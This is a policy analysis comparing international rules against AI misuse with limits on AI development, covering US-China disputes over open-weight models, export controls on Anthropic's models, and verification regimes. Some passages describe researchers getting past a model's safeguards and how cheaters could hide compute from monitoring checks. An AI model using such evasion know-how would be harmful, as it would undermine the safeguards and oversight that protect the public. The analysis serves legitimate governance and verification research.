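- possessing radioactive material, or making or possessing a nuclear or radioactive device, with intent to kill, seriously injure or cause substantial damage
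- using such material or a device, or damaging a nuclear facility so that it may release radioactive material, with the same intent or in order to coerce a government or anyone else
- making a credible threat to commit such an act, or demanding material, a device or a facility by threat or force

Attempting, assisting in or organising these acts is also an offence. Each member must make all these offences crimes under its own law. It must also prosecute or extradite suspects, as Applegarth explains in *UN Adopts Nuclear Terrorism Convention; Treaty Seven Years in the Making*.

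The convention requires little that would expose a state's own nuclear work. Members exchange information about planned attacks, but no state has to provide anything that would jeopardise its security. They must "make every effort" to protect radioactive material, taking into account the International Atomic Energy Agency's recommendations. Joyner (2007), in *Countering Nuclear Terrorism*, concludes that the treaty will work only as well as its members enforce it, and singles out the security of material stored in nuclear facilities.

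### Why the treaty leaves out armies

Article 4 excludes the activities of armed forces during an armed conflict, where the laws of war apply. It also excludes what a state's military forces do "in the exercise of their official duties", to the extent that other international rules govern it. "Military forces" includes civilians who support the armed forces under their formal command. A soldier who stole plutonium to sell to a terrorist group would presumably not be acting in the exercise of official duties, so the treaty would still apply.

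The nuclear powers had an obvious reason to want this exclusion. The crew of a missile submarine possesses nuclear devices meant to kill people if the order comes. Without Article 4, a prosecutor in another country could argue that the crew had committed the first offence on the list. The crew's lawyers would answer that it did not act "unlawfully", and a foreign court would then have to decide whether nuclear deterrence is legal, which no nuclear power would have wanted.

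Yet the exclusion delayed the treaty more than anything else did, according to NTI, an American research group on nuclear risks. Many states without nuclear weapons, especially in the Non-Aligned Movement, feared that exempting armies would look like approval of their using nuclear weapons. Both sides could sign without giving up their views after negotiators added a paragraph stating that the treaty does not address, "in any way", whether states may lawfully use or threaten to use nuclear weapons.

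The drafters based Article 4 on two earlier treaties, one on terrorist bombings and one on terrorist financing, so its approach was already familiar, and a large majority supported the wording. In the final week of talks, Cuba, Egypt, Iran and the United States each had new proposals. The coordinator, Albert Hoffmann of South Africa, saw that none had general support and asked the four sponsors to consider withdrawing them, which they all did. Hoffmann later told reporters that negotiators had left some proposals out to make universal adoption easier, Applegarth reports.

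Several governments objected after the text passed, according to the United Nations press release. Iran said the phrase "official duties" was so vague that it would exempt most military activity from the treaty, even activity that amounted to nuclear terrorism. Egypt said that states, as well as private groups, can commit terrorist acts. Pakistan worried that the article might seem to permit attacks on another country's nuclear installations, but it had dropped its amendment after assurances from the main sponsors. Syria had hoped for an explicit ban on the use of nuclear weapons by armies. Cuba complained that the treaty gave guarantees to states with nuclear weapons, and repeated its 2004 call for disarmament.

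These states still joined the consensus, apparently because they wanted a treaty against nuclear terrorism more than they wanted to win the argument about armies. The exclusion therefore helped agreement unevenly, since the nuclear powers got something they needed while the other states postponed a complaint.

Not every state that joined the consensus in New York went on to ratify. Cuba became a party in 2009, but NTI lists Egypt and Syria among 28 states that have signed but not ratified. The United States ratified only in September 2015, as the hundredth state. Ecuador became the 127th party in 2025, twenty years after adoption. Some of the delay reflects slow and busy parliaments rather than opposition, but a misuse rule that needs ratification spreads much more slowly than one the Security Council imposes.

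### Who is bound, and how far the cases apply to AI

The nuclear case suggests that states object to being bound as well as to being inspected, at least when a rule touches a weapon they mean to keep. The Nuclear Terrorism Convention would not have involved inspecting armies, yet it still had to leave them out. States do not always refuse to be bound. Governments bound themselves in the Biological Weapons Convention, but they were giving up the weapon and did not have to let anyone check.

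A limit on AI development would bind states and let outsiders check their compliance, the two things that caused trouble in these cases. In 2001 the United States objected to the protocol mainly to protect secrets, since it had already renounced biological weapons. A cap on AI training would also threaten the capability states want to develop, so it would probably intrude on their sovereignty more than anything in the protocol.

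The comparison with biology may be too pessimistic about verification. By Mahley's reasoning, the largest AI training runs are more like the chemical industry than like biology, because they need large, recognisable sites. The objection that inspectors could never find the relevant facilities applies better to small groups that adapt open-weight models, which are the groups a misuse rule has to reach.

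The compromise over armies would also be harder to copy in a limit on AI development. It works for nuclear terrorism because the treaty is about who has the device and what they intend, but loss of control over an AI system doesn't depend on either. If a military system escaped its operators' control, the lawful authority of the officers who built it wouldn't make it any less dangerous. Exempting armies might win a limit more signatures, but it would leave the danger from military systems in place.

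## Where rules against misuse also divide states

Governments accepted Resolution 1540 and the Nuclear Terrorism Convention partly because none of them wants a terrorist group to have a nuclear bomb. The first part of the asymmetry claim is that states' interests align on AI in the same way, because every state fears misuse. After the American and Chinese presidents met in May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent similarly said the two countries would work on best practices "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models" (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*).

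A rule against misuse is harder to apply to a general-purpose model than to a bomb. A model that could help a criminal break into a hospital's network could also help the hospital's engineers find the weakness first, earn its developer a great deal of money, and help an intelligence agency read a rival government's messages. A rule that keeps the model from criminals also affects who else may have it, and governments often disagree about that.

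### Open-weight models

A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can keep improving its safeguards after release. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the American developer Anthropic describes its safeguards. Smaller AI systems called classifiers monitor users' requests and block those that look like preparation for a cyberattack. The company also trains the model to decline dangerous requests and searches past use for signs of misuse. In June 2026, after researchers at Amazon found a way round the safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked their technique more than 99% of the time.

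These methods fail when people can run the model on their own machines. Users can then leave out the classifier, make requests that nobody else sees, and train the model further so that it stops refusing. MacCarthy and Schonander call the security of open-weight models an unsolved technical problem.

A misuse rule that covered only closed models would miss open-weight models, which terrorists could use with the least risk of being noticed. Developers cannot recall open-weight models, so a rule that covered them would have to apply before publication. Governments could, for example, make developers test each model for dangerous abilities and withhold the weights of any model that has them. This would burden China more than the United States, because Chinese developers release almost all their models openly, while the strongest American models are closed.

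MacCarthy and Schonander explain that China has used open release to embed its models in products and infrastructure at home and abroad. They expect Beijing to see American pressure on open-weight models as a backdoor attempt to hold back its AI industry, and they advise American negotiators against such pressure.

If Washington proposed restricting open-weight models because of terrorism, Chinese officials could reasonably doubt that terrorism was the main reason. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reported that after the Chinese company Moonshot released its open-weight model Kimi K3 in July 2026, American officials considered discouraging the use of Chinese models through procurement restrictions and security warnings. *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quoted Chinese experts who thought Washington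 feared losing its technological dominance. Washington had imposed no general ban by mid-October (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). In November, however, a joint report published by the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) called open-weight release a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent.

American policy also favours open-weight models. The United States does not restrict them, in line with a government report of July 2024, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encourages them for their "geostrategic value". The House report found that American businesses use Chinese models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as frontier models. It also found that the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative, and its first set of recommendations is about building one. Concern about Chinese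 open-weight models thus leads the United States towards publishing more of its own, and a strict misuse rule would hinder both countries' plans.

Bessent said in September that he expected talks with China to cover both open and closed models (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*). MacCarthy and Schonander think the two countries could work together to make open-weight models more secure. This would require little of either side and might help Chinese developers, but in the meantime it would not stop anyone from publishing a dangerous model.

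### Who gets access to Mythos and Fable

When a developer keeps a dangerous model closed, somebody has to decide who may use it. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown software flaws and that it would not release the model to the public. Instead, it gave about 50 organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their own software before attackers found the same flaws. The first members included Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026). Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the members had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, so the company had good reason to worry about criminals getting the model.

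In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries to its programme. They included Samsung and NATO, according to 9to5Mac (2026), citing the Financial Times. MacCarthy and Schonander note that the programme had no Chinese members and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Semafor described this as a refusal to Beijing itself.

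Anthropic estimated that, for most of its partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A large Chinese bank or power company could easily meet that standard. The most likely reason to exclude such a company is that the Chinese state might get the model through it. That fear is reasonable but has little to do with terrorists. Chinese users benefit when Glasswing members repair software sold worldwide. But China's own software gets no such attention, and Chinese planners have to assume that American organisations are learning about flaws before they do.

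The US government then imposed a much cruder restriction. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against requests about hacking and biology. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. On 12 June the government used export controls to order Anthropic to deny both versions to all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. The order applied even to the company's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Because Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, it turned off both versions for everyone.

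Accounts of the government's reasons differ. Anthropic said the order came after officials learned of the Amazon researchers' technique, which it considered minor. In its tests, several less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but if the result is right, the order denied foreigners a capability that a Chinese model already offered. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Amodei had refused to fix the problem. Albergotti (2026), citing one unnamed source, reported in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that the White House also suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said officials had not mentioned this. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters wrote that Washington was worried about military intelligence in China,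 Russia and other countries misusing advanced models.

If these last two reports are right, the order was at least partly a measure against rival states. Its terms suit that purpose better than counterterrorism. It restricted access by citizenship, whereas a rule aimed at terrorists would try to identify dangerous users. Under the order, an American criminal could have kept access to Fable 5 while a security team at a Danish hospital lost it.

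The government soon eased the restrictions. On 26 June it let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it dropped the licence requirement for both models, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day, but Mythos 5 came back more slowly. In mid-July MacCarthy and Schonander wrote that only approved American users could use it, and in September its successor was still available only to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement, Thomas and colleagues report.

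The order treated allies and rivals alike, so it also matters to countries that are not competing with the United States in AI. Their hospitals and banks may come to rely on models that Washington can suddenly turn off. Pakistan made a similar complaint about supplier clubs in 2004.

It is less clear that the order helped American business. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) pointed out that the value of Anthropic and OpenAI depends on customers worldwide adopting their best models. Kitson's *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (2026) summarised a CNBC report that such measures might benefit Chinese companies.

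### Hackers who work for states

Governments would also have to agree on who counts as a non-state actor. Under Resolution 1540, this depends on whether a person acts under a state's lawful authority. That is usually easy to establish for nuclear weapons, because most governments that have them say so, but it is harder for cyberattacks, because governments that attack through hackers usually deny it.

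*What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes several campaigns that American officials attribute to China. In one, Volt Typhoon, hackers have got into critical infrastructure in the United States, which they could disrupt in a future conflict. Another, Salt Typhoon, may have exposed the phone data of nearly every American. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that "China-affiliated actors" had used AI to run a largely autonomous espionage campaign against 30 targets and had succeeded against several.

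"China-affiliated" could describe an intelligence officer, a contractor, or a criminal who sells stolen data to a ministry. A misuse rule modelled on Resolution 1540 would exempt the officer, because he acts under state authority, but would require China to prosecute the criminal. Beijing could claim the exemption for its officer only by admitting to the attack, so it would more likely say that it was looking for unknown criminals. The United States might be unable to disprove this without revealing how it watches the hackers.

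A government can also benefit from hackers without employing them. It can leave a gang alone as long as the gang attacks only foreigners, and then deny responsibility for the attacks. Such a government would give up considerable sovereignty by promising to police hackers, because it would lose a useful weapon.

Private companies can be just as hard to classify. CSIS reports that Chinese-linked firms have used AI and public information to produce and sell intelligence about American military movements during the war with Iran. The firms are private, but the Chinese state supports companies like them as part of its plan to develop AI for defence. Washington would probably want a misuse rule to cover them, but Beijing would probably call them legitimate companies.

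The United States has its own reasons to keep the definition vague. When reporters asked President Trump about Chinese cyberattacks after the May summit, he answered, "what they do, we do too." CSIS treats this as a surprising concession, since American intelligence agencies describe China as the most active cyber threat. The remark suggests that neither government would welcome a rule that let outsiders examine its relations with hackers. The United States also does not always punish attacks against it. In December 2025 the administration paused plans for sanctions over Salt Typhoon because officials feared damaging a trade deal.

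The two countries could still cooperate against criminals whom neither wants to protect. Chan's proposed emergency line would help them do so, but it would do little about attacks that one of the governments ordered.

### Tools that governments want for themselves

With code-breaking, a government's fear of misuse is especially hard to separate from its own desire for the capability. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the findings to the US government, restricted access to them and withheld their methods. Breaking this cryptography might allow criminals to steal from banks, or an intelligence agency to read foreign governments' messages.

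*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had not broken encryption but told officials they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all paused, according to *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post based on two unnamed sources. The report adds that the National Security Agency (NSA) is considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive research and give the agency a first look at any significant findings.

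The NSA is America's main code-breaking agency, so a first look would give it a chance to exploit a weakness before others fixed it. So far, the agency has also helped defenders by warning the public in December and urging a quick move to newer standards that do not share the weaknesses. But foreign governments couldn't tell whether it had disclosed everything it knew. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide "who sees what when". Beijing would presumably say the same about discoveries made in China, so a shared rule on code-breaking would have to let each government control its own secrets.

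This episode also complicates the asymmetry claim because the US government, which usually resists calls to slow AI down, persuaded its leading AI companies to stop a line of research. It gave up no sovereignty, because no foreign government had a say in the pause or a right to check it. The pause shows that a state will sometimes hold back its own developers, but it is poor evidence that the state would promise a rival that it would.

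The same conflict affects ordinary software flaws. An agency that finds a flaw can report it so the developer can fix it, or keep it secret for use against an enemy. Criminals may also find a flaw that is kept secret. Finding and fixing as many flaws as possible would protect best against misuse, but it would also take away some of the agencies' weapons. CSIS notes that the first part of the Trump administration's cyber strategy emphasises deterrence through offensive operations, so Washington is unlikely to give these weapons up.

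### How much a narrower rule would avoid

Many of these conflicts are about hacking, so a rule that covered only biological, chemical and nuclear weapons would avoid most of them. MacCarthy and Schonander give a short list of risks for the United States and China to discuss, which includes these weapons, cyberattacks, and AI errors that could cause catastrophic harm to infrastructure. They see all of these as technical problems that require no concession from either country.

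That description fits biological and chemical weapons better than hacking. Nearly every state has renounced these weapons by treaty, so no government can openly say that its agents need a model's help to make them. A contagious disease might also spread back to the country that released it, so governments have less reason to shelter people who work on pathogens than people who steal data. The existing nuclear powers already have working weapon designs, and a terrorist group would still need nuclear material, which governments have tried to control for decades.

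A narrow rule would also make access to AI models less contentious. A foreign bank loses nothing if a model refuses to explain how to make a virus more dangerous. Vaccine researchers might lose something, and government biodefence laboratories would probably want models without the usual safeguards. The secrecy of those laboratories was one reason the biological weapons protocol failed in 2001, so a rule that let outsiders ask how they use AI would face the same problem.

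A narrow rule would reduce the problem of open-weight models but not eliminate it. It would only have to stop developers from publishing models that gave serious help with such weapons. Developers could also leave the most dangerous material out of the training data, so that a model would reveal less if its safeguards were removed. Beijing might accept a narrow rule even if it refused a broader limit on open release. But as models became more capable, the rule would cover more of them, and it might eventually restrict the ones Chinese companies most want to publish.

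Governments that want the same result may still struggle to agree on a rule against misuse if they don't trust each other enough. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that the United States and China should not aim for a binding treaty, or even shared norms. The analyst Paul Triolo had suggested that the two governments define red lines on several subjects, including biosecurity and use by non-state actors. MacCarthy and Schonander thought this was too much to expect from the next phase of talks, because the two sides first needed to rebuild some trust.

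States' interests align most strongly on keeping biological and chemical weapons from terrorists, and nearly as strongly on nuclear weapons. They align fairly well on stopping criminal attacks against banks and hospitals, at least among governments that do not profit from the criminals. They align only weakly on espionage, attacks on infrastructure and code-breaking, because governments do these things themselves and intend to continue. Chan's proposed guidelines would cover cyberattacks as well as chemistry and biology, and might be easier to negotiate if the two governments dealt with cyberattacks separately.

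## What compliance checks would have to see under each kind of rule

If two governments promise to keep AI away from people who want to make biological weapons, each will want some evidence that the other is keeping the promise. According to the second part of the asymmetry claim, modest evidence is enough to check a misuse rule, while a development limit would force states to open their laboratories and data centres to a rival. The table below lists possible checks from least to most intrusive.

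| Check | What outsiders see | Use in a misuse rule | Use in a development limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws and self-reports | Statutes, prosecutions, notices | Showing that helping terrorists is a crime | Giving notice of large training runs |
| Customer checks and security audits | How a company screens users and guards its models | Preventing misuse and theft | Deciding whether a developer may continue |
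| Registers of chips and data centres | Who owns which chips, and where | Catching chip smugglers | Finding every site that could break a cap |
| Checks on what chips are computing | Records of the work, and sometimes the code | Confirming that a dangerous model does only approved work | Confirming that nobody is training above a cap |
| Resident inspectors, interviews and limits on research | Staff, experiments and unpublished ideas | Rarely needed | Stopping progress that requires few chips |

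The order is only approximate. An audit of one company's security could reveal more than a list of every data centre in the country.

### Reports, customer checks and audits

Under Resolution 1540, states show compliance mostly by reporting on themselves. A limit on AI development can also rely on reports. Scholefield and colleagues note that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required reports from developers that trained models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Two governments could promise each other similar notices, which might cover only who is training a model, when, and at roughly what scale.

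Customer checks reveal more, because somebody has to look at how people use a model. Many AI companies already run classifiers on users' requests, so a misuse rule could extend this practice without much new technology. Convincing a foreign government that the classifiers see every request would be harder. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, considers using the same tool to catch people who use AI for banned AI research, and expects that adding a forbidden topic to the classifiers would be fairly easy but proving to outside inspectors that the monitoring is complete would be much harder. A company could show inspectors a thousand servers running the classifier while it ran a few others without it.

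Screening customers also achieves little if a thief can copy the model. An auditor checking for protection against theft has to learn where a company keeps the model's weights (its trained parameters), who can copy them and what protects the network, all of which a thief would also want to know. Standards for this work are still emerging, and NIST, the American standards agency, scheduled a workshop on them for July 2026. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart estimate that protection against the most capable states could take many years to build. If a treaty depended on that protection, other countries would also need a way to confirm that it worked, even against the company's own staff.

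The conditional treaty that Scholefield and colleagues proposed in March 2025 would also require developers above a compute threshold to undergo audits of their models, information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The treaty would limit development, but its security audit would be much like the one a serious misuse rule requires.

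States would give up more by letting the institutes pause projects than by letting them audit. The institutes would base those pauses on tests that, as Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge, nobody yet knows how to make valid, reliable and comprehensive. Changing the wording of a prompt can change a model's score significantly, and Britain's institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. A government that had to halt a valuable project on such evidence would have good grounds to object, and its rivals could not easily tell whether the objection was honest. The treaty would also need a way to find developers that never came forward for an audit.

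### What the strictest draft requires

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that goes much further. It would halt progress towards superintelligence, defined there as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The drafters, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation, believe that only a halt is acceptable, but say the political will for one does not exist today.

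The draft, published in November 2025, divides AI training by the amount of compute it uses:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is forbidden.
- Further training of an existing model is forbidden above 10²³ FLOP.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, new training needs approval and monitoring.
- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train without asking.

The ban would have covered models that already existed when the draft appeared. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit.

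To get approval for a medium-sized training run, a developer must give officials supervised access to all its training code and data before the run starts. It may use only techniques on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors must both be at the site and agree in writing, so either country could veto such a run in any member state, even though the model would be far smaller than today's best.

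The draft covers governments' own projects as well as companies'. Each state promises not to conduct forbidden training itself and must report its own medium-sized runs. The Nuclear Terrorism Convention left armies out. This draft includes them, but sensitive sites could have more automated checks and less physical access for foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues still want proof that military and intelligence data centres are not being used for dangerous AI work, and they acknowledge that states may think the different treatment is unfair.

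The draft also requires a register of chips. Within 120 days after the draft takes effect, each state must locate every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, a common data-centre chip, and bring it into a declared site. The state must then report where each group is, how many chips it contains, their types and serial numbers, and how they are connected. It must update the register at least every 90 days. Moving chips requires 14 days' notice and approval, and a broken chip counts as a working one until officials certify its destruction. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals but could apply to a university department or a start-up.

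*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that declaring who owns chips in a register is less sensitive for a state than declaring what the chips are doing, because a list of data centres does not help a rival build a model. The rival could use the list to choose military targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were despite the same risk.

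Registers also need little new technology. Scher and Thiergart think a register could be ready in less than a year, and inspectors could confirm it by visiting data centres and counting chips. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could track new chips from the factory. The millions of chips companies have already sold would be harder to find, since nobody has tracked them centrally.

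A misuse rule could use the same register to keep chips from smugglers. The register would help less against a terrorist with an open-weight model, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, and some small models run on a laptop.

### Why a low cap reaches small sites

The draft monitors groups of chips as small as 16 because its caps on training are so low. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If 16 of them run at 40% of capacity, together they perform

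16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second.

At that rate, reaching 10²⁴ FLOP takes about five years, and reaching 10²² takes about 18 days. Scher and colleagues estimate two years and 7.3 days, because they assume a more efficient user who runs the chips at 50% of capacity and uses less precise arithmetic, which doubles the chips' speed. Under either assumption, somebody with 16 undeclared chips could secretly finish a training run that needs approval in under three weeks, but a forbidden one would take years.

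A cheat can shorten the wait by using more chips. One chip at 40% of capacity performs about 1.3 × 10²² operations in a year, which gives the following numbers:

| Cap on training (FLOP) | H100-class chips needed to reach it in a year |
|---|---|
| 10²² | Fewer than 1 |
| 10²³ | About 8 |
| 10²⁴ | About 80 |
| 10²⁵ | About 800 |
| 10²⁶ | About 8,000 |

Scher and colleagues believe that intelligence services could probably find data centres with around 10,000 chips because their size and power supply are noticeable. They are unsure about 1,000 chips and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. So to break a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP within a year, a state would need a site nearly large enough for foreign intelligence to notice. To break a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in the same time, it would need ten servers with eight chips each, which would fit in an ordinary office building.

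A state could also spread a large run over many sites. In Scher and Thiergart's example, a run that needs 100,000 chips uses 20 data centres with 5,000 each. Even if this cost 30% more than using one site, a government determined to cheat could afford it. The halt agreement therefore treats chips in different places as one group if they have fast enough connections or work on the same task.

Better algorithms make the problem worse every year. Both MIRI studies use an estimate that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 80 chips running for a year to train would need only one chip four years later. To keep that ability from spreading, inspectors would have to check offices as well as data centres, and eventually people's homes. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would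 be wrong to try, which is one reason their draft restricts research as well as chips.

Baker and colleagues avoid this problem by considering only AI work that uses thousands of chips for several months. This excludes consumer hardware, but they admit that smaller uses of a frontier model might also be dangerous. They expect that inspections could only delay the spread of a given ability, with the aim of giving governments time to prepare defences.

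### Checking what chips are computing

A complete register of data centres doesn't show whether a particular one is being used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model. For that, inspectors need evidence about the work itself, which includes some of a country's most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart suggest that in some futures a government might guard its AI code as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons.

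Like Scher and Thiergart, Baker and colleagues assume that the cheat is a state with plenty of money and expertise. Scher and Thiergart want checks that would make a violation many times harder, for instance by making a forbidden training run take more than a hundred times as long. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, break the inspectors' task into four questions: whether the declared work happened as described, whether it followed the rules, whether the declared data centres were also used for something else, and whether there are any undeclared data centres. A cheat would exploit whichever question the inspectors were worst at answering, so inspectors need good answers to all four.

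Researchers have focused much of their effort on checking data centres' records by repeating some of the recorded work. The operator logs what the chips did and gives inspectors a hash of the log, a short code that will no longer match if anybody alters the log. The inspectors choose parts of the log at random, and a computer that both sides trust repeats the work recorded there. If the results match, the inspectors learn that the log was accurate without seeing the model. They then add up the declared work to see whether the chips had enough time left for a forbidden run.

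The trusted computer is itself a problem, because American and Chinese officials would both have to believe that none of the companies that designed and made its parts had hidden a backdoor in them. Scher and Thiergart think this could take years of joint work.

Baker and colleagues call their methods the six layers. One uses security features inside the AI chips. Two use separate devices, which either copy data moving between chips or measure things like their power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spies. States could use the human methods soonest, but nobody knows how well they would work against a small and loyal team. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. They give no dates, whereas Scher and Thiergart estimate how long several methods would take:

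| Method | Estimated time until use |
|---|---|
| Counting chips during visits | Less than a year |
| Limiting the data that can move between groups of chips, so that they can answer users but not train together | Soon, with small changes to existing equipment |
| Comparing power use with a pattern that inspectors recorded while they could see the code | Less than two years |
| Adding a secure processor and a tamper-proof box to existing chips | One to three years |
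| Replacing existing chips with more secure ones | Two to five years |

More access can make up for missing technology. Inspectors who could read the code would not have to work out what it was doing from a power meter. But they would also learn secrets, and Scher and Thiergart suggest that they might have to live at the site for a while with limited contact with home. Replacing insecure chips would be expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that 4 million H100s, at $30,000 each, would cost $120 billion.

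### What the tests of 2026 found

Scher and Thiergart made their estimates in November 2024, assuming that somebody would do the work. Two years later, researchers have tested some of the parts.

Power readings would be a convenient check because they reveal little about the model. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how much computing a cheat could hide from this check on Nvidia's older A100 chips. In the worst case, inspectors with only power readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. A cheat who matched the expected energy use could hide at least 41%. Letting inspectors repeat the declared work cut the figure to 5.9% under the most favourable restrictions.

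Even 5.9% of a large data centre's capacity is a lot of computing. If the same share applied to a site with 100,000 H100-class chips, the operator could hide the work of nearly 6,000 of them. Running at 40% of capacity, those chips would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about five days but would need well over a year to reach 10²⁶. So the same check could be useful for enforcing a high cap but almost useless for enforcing a low one.

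*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the electric current in an H200, the H100's successor. Some of the measurements come from cases where someone hid training inside a declared service for users.

Repeating a computation to check it can give a slightly different result, because AI chips do many approximate calculations at the same time. A cheat could blame a mismatch on this noise or use it to hide extra computing. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) describes a way to make the repeated work match the original exactly.

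*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes monitoring a data centre's cables instead of its chips. Devices would compute hashes of all the data entering or leaving the building. An auditor could later demand the data behind any hash, and a special facility would check it without exposing the secrets in it. A forbidden model is much less useful if nobody can secretly get it, or its answers, out of the building. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Somebody could still carry a disk out, so the building would need guards too.

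Secure hardware can also keep the evidence private, but so far only on a small scale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that this protection on current AI chips does not support work spread over several chips, while frontier training uses hundreds or thousands. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a workaround in which a company records the values that pass between blocks of a model and later repeats only selected blocks inside secure hardware. The system is meant to reassure a company's customers, who are much less able to cheat or spy than a rival state.

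In an earlier demonstration, the British AI Security Institute, the developer Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined ran a confidential safety evaluation. According to Lawfare, this approach improves on human inspectors, who remember whatever they see, because both sides can examine a program beforehand to make sure it passes on only what they agreed. But the participants in this test wanted it to succeed, and Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break the chip security such tests depend on.

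No complete system is ready. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot the firm is building, which copies network data and repeats work on a single rack of H200 chips. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* summarises Amodo's grades for progress across the field. The basic algorithms have advanced considerably, but the security of the computers that repeat the work, the installation of the network devices and the physical audits are all "not on track". Attempts to break the system for repeating work have not begun. Both companies develop this technology and benefit when others fund it, so they have reasons to stress both its promise and the work that remains. But they probably wouldn't call their own field behind schedule if it were nearly ready.

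### Inspectors, interviews and limits on research

The most intrusive checks concern people and their ideas. The halt agreement restricts research that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts work on better AI chips and on ways to train models outside monitored sites. States could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue if it did not advance AI's general abilities. In the United States, the ban on publishing would face the free speech objection that McBride and Thierer raise.

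To check these restrictions, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics, while the researcher's home country watched for misconduct. The two governments could also track where these researchers work and place their own auditors inside organisations that seemed especially risky.

The draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. These are short-notice visits to suspected sites, and a state must let inspectors in within 24 hours. But every inspection needs the agreement of an executive council whose initial members are the United States and China. Each could veto an inspection of itself, so the treaty would be strictest for the states with the least AI. A veto would look suspicious, though, and the draft lets both powers use their own intelligence services to check on each other.

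Limits on research need such methods, according to Scher, because some research takes very few chips. About half of the new techniques behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing power to develop than eight H100s provide, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small. Skilled researchers are easier to find, since probably only thousands or tens of thousands of them matter to frontier AI.

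Scher lists 28 ways to check or support limits on research, and several already exist in other fields. America's nuclear regulator has kept resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. Its financial regulator pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty could offer similar rewards, and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. Governments could introduce whistleblower schemes and interviews quickly, while most checks on chips still need years of research. Scher warns that governments could misuse some of these methods to repress their own citizens.

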